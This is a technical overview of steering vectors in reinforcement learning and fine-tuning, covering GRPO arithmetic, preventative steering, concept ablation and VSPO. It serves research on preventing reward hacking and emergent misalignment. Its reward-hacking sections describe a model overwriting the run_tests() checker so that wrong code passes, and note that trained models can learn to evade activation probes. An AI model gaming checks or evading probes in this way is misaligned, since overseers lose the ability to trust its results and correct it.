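# Steering vectors during reinforcement learning, and how training interventions compare

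## Steering vectors, reinforcement learning and the places where they meet

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that shifts the model's behavior when added to them. Researchers have found such directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other traits. Most of their work applies the vector after training, while the model generates text. The weights don't change, so the old behavior returns when the vector is removed.

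Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The model answers the same prompt several times, a program or another model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In papers from 2025 and 2026, several research groups used steering vectors during this process to influence what a model learns from its rewards. If this works, the developer can remove the vector after training and keep its effect. A vector might help a model learn a behavior that it almost never shows on its own, or keep it from learning one that the scoring rewards by accident.

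### How a steering vector works

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, which at each token position is a vector, the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer applies a linear projection to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the stream. The output stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

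This additive structure makes steering simple. Layer 20 computes the same result whether layer 15 or an experimenter added a given vector to the stream.

The usual recipe for finding a useful vector is difference in means. The experimenter collects answers that show the trait and answers that lack it, runs the model over both sets, records the activation h at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

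v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, average over the tokens of each answer before they average over answers. Steering then replaces h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the trait.

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and the mean activation were (4, 1) over polite answers and (1, 2) over rude ones. Then v = (3, −1), and steering an activation of (2, 2) with α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 1.5). The second coordinate also changes, though it may have nothing to do with politeness and may differ only because the polite answers in the sample happened to be longer. v includes every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones.

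Matched pairs reduce this problem. If every answer with the trait is paired with an answer to the same prompt without it, the difference of the two means equals the mean of the differences within pairs, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. The vector v approximates each of those differences well when they all point in roughly the same direction, but fits few of them when they scatter. An early paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used only a single contrasting pair of prompts, such as love and hate. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages over 200 pairs for each behavior.

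The choice of layer and strength also matters. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common procedure that computes a candidate vector for every layer and token position, then picks one. Adding αv changes both the length and direction of h, and Chen and colleagues warn that a large α can push the activation outside the range that the later layers were trained on.

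An optimizer can also train v directly, instead of computing it as a difference in means. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trains v to reproduce the effect of a hint by raising the probability of answers the model gives with a hint in the prompt, relative to answers it gives without one. A penalty keeps the steered model close to the unsteered one.

### How GRPO updates a model

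Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant for reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO at large scale in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained their base model with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, without giving it worked solutions to copy. Its average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training.

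In this setting the model in training goes by the name of policy, because it defines a probability distribution over answers, and each complete answer sampled from it is a rollout. A GRPO step begins with one prompt and a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16. A checker assigns each rollout a reward r, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. From the rewards the trainer computes an advantage for each rollout, which expresses how much better or worse it did than its group:

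A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a prompt. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the others in its group.

Take a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four; *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) does, and its formula would give 1.5 and −0.5. Now let all four rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards give no gradient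 at all for that prompt. (The standard deviation is zero as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.)

The advantages feed into the update through a probability ratio. For each token, ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled the rollout. The trainer maximizes the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

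where clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2 and the correct rollout's advantage of 1.73, raising a token's probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller of the two, it no longer depends on ρ, and that token's gradient vanishes. For a wrong rollout the gradient vanishes once ρ has fallen below 0.8. The clip only stops movement that the advantage has already driven far enough: if a token from a wrong rollout has become more likely, say with ρ = 1.3, the gradient that pushes it back down remains.

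The last part is a KL penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model. It grows as the policy's distribution over answers moves away from the reference model's. The standard form, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adds the penalty to the loss and does not change the rewards. Some training runs omit the penalty; *AgentMath* (2025) does so to let the policy explore more freely.

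For rewards of 0 and 1 there is an exact expression for what all this amounts to. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set clipping and the KL term aside, which is legitimate for the first update after sampling, and show that with k correct rollouts out of G the prompt's update is

σ × (mean gradient of the correct rollouts − mean gradient of the wrong ones), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

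Here "gradient" means the gradient of a rollout's log-probability, the change in weights that would make that rollout more likely. The factor σ is the standard deviation in the denominator of the advantage. It is 0.433 for one success in four, 0.5 for two in four, and zero when all the rollouts in the group succeed or all fail.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of size G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick put the overall share at 44% for groups of eight across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

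Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more relative weight to questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. In a group of 16 with one success, the successful rollout gets an advantage of √15, about 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. The lopsided group still produces a smaller update overall, because only one rollout has that large advantage, but the division raises the group's weight from roughly a quarter of the even group's to roughly half. Rare successes therefore have an outsized influence in GRPO, regardless of what produced them.

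All of this assumes that the policy samples the rare success. A behavior that appears in one rollout out of a hundred will appear in only about 8% of groups of eight, and the other 92% contain no example of it to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues say they added a steering vector because a reward bonus can favor a behavior only after the policy has sampled it.

### Reward hacking

A checker is always a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that makes a model more likely to give answers that score high on the measured reward but do worse on the true objective. Padding an answer because the judge scores long answers higher is a mild case. Tampering with the tests is a more blatant one. In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark study that grew out of the MATS training program for AI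 safety researchers, a model solving a programming problem could pass with a wrong solution by writing its own version of run_tests(), the function that checked its code.

Such a rollout could appear in the group of four. Three honest attempts fail, and the fourth is just as wrong but overrides the check with a function that tests nothing, so it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The hack's advantage is 1.73, each honest failure's is −0.58, and the update is the same as if the hack's text had been a correct answer. The GRPO formulas can't distinguish the two cases because their only information about quality is the checker's result. The problem is worse on hard problems, where honest success is rare. A hack is then often the only rollout in its group with any reward, and a rollout's advantage is largest when it is the only success.

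Developers worry that shortcuts will spoil the task at hand and also change how the model behaves elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe recent evidence that seemingly harmless shortcuts can generalize into deception and gaming of oversight.

The obvious remedy is a better checker, and where one exists, a more complicated method is hard to justify. But developers usually do not know about the checker's flaw when training starts. Methods that act on the tendency to hack, wherever it appears, may therefore be useful, and a direction in activation space is one possible way to identify that tendency.

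### Where a vector can enter the training loop

The loop of sampling, scoring and updating offers five places for a vector.

1. The trainer can add the vector while the policy samples its rollouts, as Zhang and colleagues do at several strengths before applying the update to the policy without the vector.
2. The vector can be present in the forward pass of the update, when the model processes the training text again to compute the gradient; the known uses of this in supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given answers) include preventative steering, which adds the vector of an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.
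3. The vector can help to score rollouts, as when Chen and colleagues measure how far each wrong answer's activations lie along a direction that separates correct from wrong answers, and adjust its advantage accordingly.
4. The vector can be the only trainable parameter, with every original weight frozen; *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained with a GRPO-like objective.
5. The vector can decide which weights receive a gradient, for example by directing whatever matches a trait into one small set of added weights and everything else into another.

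Text sampled under steering is off-policy for the unsteered model, which receives the update but did not write the text and might have given some of its tokens a very low probability. The denominator of the ratio ρ should therefore be the probability under the steered model that sampled the text. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, which also steers during rollouts, handles this with a bounded correction weight on each token.

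Adding a steering vector to the forward pass of the update changes what the weights learn from the text but not the text itself. If the vector already supplies part of the shift needed to fit the text, the gradient builds less of that part into the weights, and removing the vector after training removes what it supplied.

Scoring avoids both complications because it doesn't directly alter activations. But once activations influence the advantage, training can change the activations as well as the answers, so a score that tracked the trait at the start may track it less well later. *Steering RL Training* cites earlier evidence that models under enough optimization can learn to evade probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations.

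### What a fair comparison needs

Papers in this area tend to report that their intervention beats some alternative, and how much that result means depends on the alternative. Studies of reward hacking need two reference runs. The first trains on the flawed environment with no intervention. Without it, a low hack rate after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention worked, since the policy might never have found the flaw in the number of steps allowed. The second trains on the same problems with the loophole closed, which shows what the model would have learned from a sound reward. An intervention that beats only the first run may still have reduced learning considerably, because a policy that hacked for half of its training is easy to outperform. *Steering RL Training* therefore judges success against the second run, requiring a hack rate that is not significantly higher and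 coding performance that is not significantly lower.

That criterion requires two measurements. The hack rate is the share of answers that exploit the flaw on test problems where the loophole is open. Task skill is measured on problems where the loophole is closed, so only a correct solution passes. Both are needed because a model that has learned nothing also has a hack rate of zero. Hacking should also be measured independently of any detector the intervention used in training, because a policy that has learned to evade a probe will also evade that probe in evaluation. *Steering RL Training* checks solutions against the full set of original tests, and it varies the name of the evaluation function at test time in case the model has only memorized one name.

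Chance also affects the results. Each training run starts from a random seed, which affects, among other things, which rollouts the policy samples, and a single early hack can change a run's outcome. Most of the monitored runs in *Steering RL Training* ended either with no hacking or with a hacking rate that had reached 40 to 60%, so an average over such runs doesn't describe any of them. A single run is even more misleading, because an intervention that fails in one run out of three will look like a complete success in two out of three single trials.

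The study trained each configuration with three seeds, which is better than the single run common elsewhere but gives little protection against a failure of that kind. If one run in three fails, three runs would all succeed with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. The significance tests average 30 scores for each problem, ten samples from each of three trained models, and then compare the two conditions problem by problem. A significant result therefore shows that these particular models differ on problems like these, but only more seeds can show how further training runs would turn out.

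## Adding or removing a trait during supervised fine-tuning

Researchers used steering vectors in supervised fine-tuning before they tried them in reinforcement learning. A model can learn unwanted behavior from its fine-tuning data along with the intended behavior. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may only get worse at medicine, or it may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call the second outcome emergent misalignment. Two methods from 2025, preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning, change the model's activations during training so that it learns the wanted part of its data without the rest.

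### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in their work on persona vectors, their name for steering vectors of character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. The trainer extracts the trait's vector, adds it to the residual stream in every forward pass of fine-tuning, trains the weights on the ordinary loss, and removes the vector before deployment. A one-dimensional example shows why pushing a model toward hallucination during training can keep it from learning to hallucinate.

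Suppose the model's activation along v is 0, and the training answers are most likely when it is s = 3. Plain fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce a shift of 3, which remains after training. If the vector supplies α = 2 throughout training, the weights need to produce only s − α = 1, and that shift of 1 remains when the vector is removed. With α = 3, the weights produce no shift along v. With α = 4, they produce a shift of −1, so the finished model shows less of the trait than it did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still changes the model as usual in other directions, provided they don't overlap with v.

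Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on a task where the wanted and unwanted lessons are hard to separate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. To the model, a true fact it has never seen looks much like an invented one, so learning to state such facts might also make it more likely to make facts up. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination.

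Preventative steering and ordinary steering of the finished model at generation both brought hallucination back to its original level, but steering at generation, at the strength this required, cut new-fact accuracy to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%. Preventative steering also preserved the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which steering at generation lowered substantially. The 14-point loss in new-fact accuracy that remained with preventative steering suggests that the hallucination vector overlaps with what the model needs to state new facts.

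The same follow-up applied preventative steering to harmless medical data, which doesn't induce the traits. Here s is 0, so the weights should learn −α and the trait should fall below its starting level. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from low scores to about zero. Evil was already at zero and stayed there. MMLU scores hardly changed.

MMLU measures knowledge, but a developer would also want to know whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that elicit sycophancy or hallucination, using steering strengths from 0 to 3. Fine-tuning without steering raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait levels that remained at strength 3, along with the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful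 requests.

| Model and trait | Trait left at strength 3 | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

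The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated on more than 96% of the test. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change in refusal.

Most of the side effects in the table are improvements. The hallucination data had badly weakened refusal. Without steering, Llama's attack success rate was 61% after training on that data, compared with 8% after the sycophancy data. The vector may have also supplied part of this shift, so that the weights learned less of it. But the Llama model trained against sycophancy became somewhat easier to attack, and results differ between benchmarks. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, sycophancy steering did not change the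 HarmBench result, but compliance with unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The weak suppression contrasts with the follow-up by Runjin Chen and Arditi, where a strength of 1.25 was enough. They steered all layers at once, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. That may explain the difference, with α small and s large in the terms of the example.

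### Ablating the concept instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method of Casademunt and colleagues, starts from a subspace, a set of directions that together represent the unwanted concept. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it, CAFT projects the residual stream away from that subspace in both the forward and the backward pass of training. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the activation h becomes

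h − VVᵀh

If the concept occupied the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The model trains with this projection applied and runs without it afterwards.

In the one-dimensional example, CAFT holds the activation at 0 whatever the weights do. Movement along v then doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient in that direction is zero and training doesn't push the weights to express the trait there. Preventative steering supplies the shift toward s that the data favors, whereas CAFT does not. Under CAFT, the optimizer can therefore still reduce the loss by expressing the trait through directions outside the subspace, so the method depends on how completely the subspace captures the concept.

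Riché and colleagues compared the two methods in nine setups with models from five families. In each setup, the training answers showed both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. For one setup, they translated a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned in general.

Of the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting had the two best trade-offs on average across the nine setups. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompt and drops the request afterwards. CAFT did worse on average. In three of the nine setups, prompting could not bring out the unwanted trait, for instance because a safety-trained model refused to produce hate speech. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in those three, CAFT was slightly better, and preventative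 steering succeeded in two.

The researchers propose replacing the fixed vector with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a new adapter learns the task, then discard the frozen one. The training loss starts lower with the frozen adapter attached, as would be expected if it already supplies part of what the new adapter would otherwise learn from the data. A version that learns when to apply the frozen adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one.

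How much better it is remains unclear, because the confidence intervals on the averages are wide. Preventative steering also used the same strength, 5, in every setup. Tang and colleagues found that its effects vary a good deal with strength, so tuning the strength might have improved its results.

### Steering toward the reference answer

The arithmetic of s − α also applies to traits that aren't harmful. Chen and colleagues, a different team from the persona-vector researchers, used it to improve ordinary fine-tuning. Reference answers differ from what a model would write itself in many ways unrelated to correctness, such as format, length and phrasing. If a vector supplies those differences during training, gradient updates can address the remaining ones.

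Before training, they let the model answer every training prompt once. They then ran the model over its own answer and over the reference answer, averaged the activations at a middle layer over the tokens of each, and subtracted:

δ = mean(h on the reference answer) − mean(h on the model's own answer)

During fine-tuning, they injected this vector at the same layer, on answer tokens only. The per-prompt vector gives the model some information about the whole reference answer at every token. This can't directly inflate the test scores, because the vectors come from training answers and none are injected at test time.

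They tried two kinds of injection. Additive injection adds the dataset's average δ at strength 0.5. Spherical injection uses each prompt's own δ and rotates h part of the way toward h + δ without changing its length. In the politeness example, adding half of (3, −1) to (2, 2) lengthens the activation from 2.83 to 3.81. Rotating (2, 2) a tenth of the way toward (5, 1), the spherical setting they used, gives about (2.11, 1.88), still with length 2.83. However, accuracy is more sensitive to the strength of rotation than of addition, and it fell to zero with rotation at full strength.

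The table shows test accuracy after plain fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with spherical injection. The benchmarks are GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (competition math), MBPP (short programming tasks), and StrategyQA (questions that take several steps of reasoning).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.1 → 64.1 | 24.6 → 27.2 | 47.0 → 45.6 | 62.7 → 63.6 |
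| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 → 80.2 | 43.2 → 47.4 | 64.8 → 65.2 | 78.2 → 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.1 → 84.6 | 44.8 → 47.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 | 71.6 → 72.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 → 61.8 | 25.0 → 27.4 | 48.2 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 64.6 |

The Qwen models improved in 11 of 12 cases, with an average gain of 2.3 points across all 12. These results are from single runs. In repeats with three seeds, the smallest model gained 3.9 points on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of about half a point, and the larger Qwen models also kept their gains on math. The gain on MBPP was 0.3 points, which is noise. Smaller differences between variants of the method may not be reliable, because additive injection with the same stated settings scored 62.9% on GSM8K in one of the paper's comparisons and 61.1% in another.

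On Llama the average gain was 0.23 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the choice of layer, which they had fixed in advance using a rule that suits the Qwen models. Layers 10 and 19 would have given Llama 63.3% on GSM8K instead of 61.8%. That is only 1.2 points above plain fine-tuning, on one dataset, so the choice of layer may not fully explain the small gain.

For code, the vector itself was wrong. They computed a second direction, from answers that failed the unit tests to answers that passed them, and compared it with the reference direction. The cosine between the two was about −0.45 in both models they checked, so steering toward the reference style steered the model away from working code.

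Two controls on the smallest model show that the vector's direction matters and that not just any disturbance helps. GSM8K accuracy fell 4.32 points below plain fine-tuning with random vectors in place of δ, and 4.56 points below it with the sign of the average vector reversed.

#### Learning from another model's answers

The largest gains came in distillation, where a stronger model, the teacher, provides the reference answers. When the teacher generated long chains of reasoning, its answers were very different from what the student would have generated, so the vector could contribute more. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on such answers to MATH problems, went from 18.1% to 33.5% over three seeds. The vector made almost no difference with teachers that answered directly.

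In the single-run results, the same student reached 41.6% on MATH without a vector, by plain distillation from a teacher that answered directly. Most of the vector's gain therefore made up for a poor match between student and teacher. Chen and colleagues later rescaled the vector to unit length and tuned its strength, and the gain on this pairing rose to 21.4 points, bringing the student to about 42.6%. With one of the reasoning teachers, the additive version lowered Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score from 62.7% to 52.8%.

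#### Does the vector really supply the shift?

Chen and colleagues checked whether the trained weights shifted the steered layer's activations along the vector. After plain fine-tuning, the shift was partly along the vector. After fine-tuning with the vector, it was almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.05. The two sets of trained adapters were nearly the same size, so training with the vector moved the weights about as far, but in other directions.

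When they also kept the vector on at test time, accuracy fell, even though the model had been trained with it on every answer token. The one-dimensional example explains this if the shift along v is mostly style and lowers accuracy somewhat. A model trained with the vector and tested without it sits at s − α, and keeping the vector moves it back to s, where plain fine-tuning ends up. Adding the vector to a plainly fine-tuned model moves it to s + α, which gave the lowest accuracy. GSM8K accuracy on the smallest model fell from 59.1% to 44.4%, and the other five combinations of model and data in this test lost between 2 and 10 points.

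All of this evidence is correlational. Chen and colleagues propose a causal test but leave it to future work. They predict that a vector that steers the untrained model more strongly should also leave less of its direction in the trained weights.

### What changes in reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have published a test of preventative steering or CAFT in reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* cites both as promising in supervised fine-tuning and notes that interventions in reinforcement learning have been studied less, but it tests other methods, as does the later paper version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) lists both methods as prior work and focuses on monitors. Chen and colleagues use a vector in reinforcement learning, but only to adjust the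 advantages of wrong answers, without changing any activations. We therefore have only theory and indirect evidence for judging whether the s − α argument would carry over to reinforcement learning.

The argument depends on a fixed target. Let q be the probability that the model shows the trait while the vector is active, and suppose that its log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), are b + w + α. Here b is the model's starting point, w is what the weights have learned, and α is the vector's contribution. If a share f of the training answers shows the trait, the average gradient on w in supervised fine-tuning is

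f(1 − q) − (1 − f)q = f − q

Learning stops when q reaches f. The more of the distance α covers, the less is left for w.

Suppose the trait is a reward hack on a problem too hard to solve honestly, so only hacks earn reward. Bay and Yearick's expression for the first GRPO update multiplies σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, by the difference between the mean gradients of rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. For w, those gradients are 1 − q and −q, which differ by 1, so the update is σ. It no longer contains the target f or depends directly on α. Training keeps pushing the model toward hacking as long as groups contain both hacks and failures.

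Suppose the trainer adds the vector only in the update and samples without it. The groups then contain as many hacks as they would have anyway, σ is the same, and in this simple model the vector gives no protection. (The calculation assumes that both probabilities in the ratio ρ include the vector, so that ρ starts at 1.)

If the vector is also active during sampling, it makes hacks more common. A model that hacks in 0.1% of its rollouts, close to the 0.09% of hacks and attempted hacks that *Steering RL Training* measured before training, would produce a hack in only 1.6% of groups of 16. A vector with α = 5 raises the hack rate to 13%, so 89% of groups contain a hack for GRPO to reinforce. If training continues until the steered model hacks 99% of the time, removing the vector lowers the rate to 40%. Without the vector, the model might never have found the hack in a short run, but it might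 have learned it completely in a longer one, in which case 40% would be an improvement.

A much stronger vector does better by this measure. With α = 10, the model hacks in 96% of rollouts from the start, so the weights have little left to learn, and after the same training the hack rate without the vector is about 0.5%. But the model would be protected from the hack largely because it was learning very little. At the start, every rollout in about half of the groups is a hack, so those groups produce no gradient. In the other groups, an honest solution earns no more than the hacks do.

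A real policy can't be described by one number, and a vector's effect on the odds may not be constant. Still, the evidence from inoculation prompting points to the same difficulty. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains the method much as the vector argument does: the prompt narrows the gap between the model's behavior and the data. Its experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues say a known drawback is that in reinforcement learning the prompt can shift exploration toward the unwanted strategy. They also cite a 75–90% reduction in the wider misalignment that follows from reward hacking in a production training run, but a model can avoid that misalignment and still learn the hack.

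Making the trait rarer during sampling avoids this problem. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds a regularizer to GRPO that discourages reward hacking across different system prompts, without detecting hacks or changing the task's reward. On coding tasks, the hack rate fell from 49.8% to almost zero, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The paper attributes the drop to reinforcement learning having fewer opportunities to sample and reinforce the hack.

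By that reasoning, CAFT should suit reinforcement learning better than preventative steering does. If the projection were active during sampling, it would make hacks rarer, and when a hack did occur, it would block the gradient along the concept's directions. The model could still earn the full reward with an honest solution, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the training answers themselves contain the trait. The weak point would again be the subspace, because a hack the model could produce without using those directions would still earn reward, and GRPO would reinforce it as soon as it appeared in a rollout.

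## Sampling answers at several steering strengths

Applying a steering vector while the policy samples makes the vector's trait more common in the rollouts. This is a drawback when the trait is a reward hack, but it could help when the developer wants a trait that the model almost never shows. Zhang and colleagues built Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO) on this idea. VSPO trains a model to answer correctly while adopting a secondary behavior, such as explaining at an expert's level, sounding cautious, being brief, or resisting a false claim in the prompt.

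Reward shaping, the usual way to train a secondary behavior, adds a score for the behavior to the reward. But Qwen3-4B, the main model in these experiments, averages 26.3 out of 100 for expertise on MMLU-Pro, and its scores fall in a narrow range around that average. A group of eight answers might score between 23 and 30. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it would strongly reinforce the answer that scored 30, even though that answer is far from expert and may have scored highest because of noise in the judge's scores.

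### The algorithm

VSPO first constructs the steering vector. The model answers a set of questions, and the trainer keeps the correct answers. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rewrites each answer in two opposite styles, for example once for an expert and once for a young learner. Both versions must be correct, and in this example the expert version must score at least 70 for expertise and the learner version at most 30. The trainer computes the difference in means between the two styles at every layer from 200 pairs, tries the vectors, and keeps the one with the best trade-off between behavior and accuracy. It then rescales that vector so that a strength of 1 moves an answer roughly to the end of the observed range of scores, and keeps it fixed during training.

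For each prompt, the policy then samples one rollout at each of several strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. In the paper's notation, β is the steering strength and α is a weight in the reward. A rollout at strength β is sampled with h + βv in place of h, and its reward is

r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ is the task reward. GRPO computes advantages from these rewards and updates the policy without the vector.

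The table shows an invented group of five answers, with α = 1. The last column gives the advantages the same answers would get if only correctness were rewarded.

| Strength β | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| −0.15 | no | −0.15 | −1.58 | −1.22 |
| 0 | yes | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.15 | yes | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
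| 0.3 | no | 0.30 | −0.63 | −1.22 |

The bonus favors the correct answer at 0.15 over the other two correct ones. It also reduces the penalty on the wrong answer at 0.3. If α is below about 1.67, every correct answer in a group with these strengths has a higher reward than every wrong one. Zhang and colleagues give no value for α.

When a group's five answers are all correct or all wrong, the size of α doesn't affect the advantages. If all five are wrong, the rewards are −0.3α, −0.15α, 0, 0.15α and 0.3α, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels α. The advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, so the most strongly steered wrong answer gets a larger advantage than the best correct answer in the table. If all five are correct, the developer wants the policy to learn from these advantages, because the answers' rewards differ only in style. But on problems the policy never solves,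 it learns the style from wrong answers. The developer can prevent this by leaving out groups without a correct answer, but not by making α smaller.

### What the bonus rewards

The bonus depends only on the strength the trainer chose, so a rollout at 0.3 gets the full bonus and a rollout at 0 gets none, regardless of how expert their explanations are.

This design needs no judge during training. With 64 prompts and 8 rollouts each, a judge would have to score 512 answers per step, while 200 pairs require at least 400 rewrites, done only once. The policy also can't exploit the bonus the way it might exploit a judge's mistakes, because nothing it writes changes β.

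However, the update acts on text, so the policy learns whatever distinguishes text sampled at high strengths from text sampled at low ones, including any unintended effects of the vector. For example, the style instructions for expert answers include concision, so the expertise vector probably also makes answers shorter, and the bonus would reinforce brevity along with expertise. If the vector had no effect, the bonuses would cancel on average, since the five strengths sum to zero.

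The bonus also keeps pushing the model for as long as steering changes the text, because the strengths in VSPO stay as far apart as they were. Only the task reward and the KL penalty limit this push. A judge's score, by contrast, stops favoring any answer once the whole group is at the top of the scale.

All this assumes that a vector computed before training still works later. Zhang and colleagues applied the expert vector to checkpoints from different stages of training, and the steered answers scored higher with each stage. But the policy was also becoming more expert, so the scores would have risen even if the vector had lost its effect. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *ERRV*. They computed a vector that points from long, wrong reasoning to short, correct reasoning, before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on two Qwen2.5 models. The cosine similarity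 between the before and after vectors was about 0.83 for both models. However, unlike VSPO, those runs did not train the models along the vector.

### Steered text and an unsteered ratio

VSPO samples from the steered model but computes both the numerator and the denominator of the probability ratio ρ without steering. Zhang and colleagues state this in an appendix and do not correct for it. They call the rollouts on-policy because the model being trained generated them, but acknowledge that a very strong contrast between the steered distributions may cause off-policy problems.

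At the start of an update, ρ is 1 for every token, even for one that the unsteered policy would hardly ever write. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 under steering and 0.1 without it. With the sampling probability in the denominator, as it should be, the ratio would be 0.2. In general it would be

ρ × w, with w = (unsteered probability) / (steered probability)

where both probabilities in w are those at the time of sampling. VSPO leaves w out and gives this token five times the weight it should have. Clipping doesn't help, because ρ measures only how far the policy has moved since it sampled the text.

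Including w also has a drawback. If steering raises a behavior from 1% of rollouts to 20%, the correct weight for each instance averages about a twentieth. The average push toward the behavior is then roughly what it would have been without steering, though normalization within groups complicates this, and it comes from many small contributions instead of a few large ones. Part of VSPO's speed on rare behaviors must therefore come from leaving w out. Without w, the update no longer follows the gradient of the unsteered policy's expected reward. It resembles supervised fine-tuning on steered answers, with positive and negative weights.

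Han and colleagues steer all rollouts toward short, correct reasoning. To correct for the steering, they derive a weight for the whole answer, which is the product of w over its tokens. Such products can become extreme. If w is typically 0.99, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is about 0.00004. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* instead multiplies each token's term by its own w and caps that weight, which keeps the weights in bounds but makes the correction approximate. Han and colleagues also gradually reduce the steering strength to zero, so the last rollouts come from the unsteered policy. They report that reasoning became about 30% shorter while accuracy stayed stable, with no steering vector at inference.

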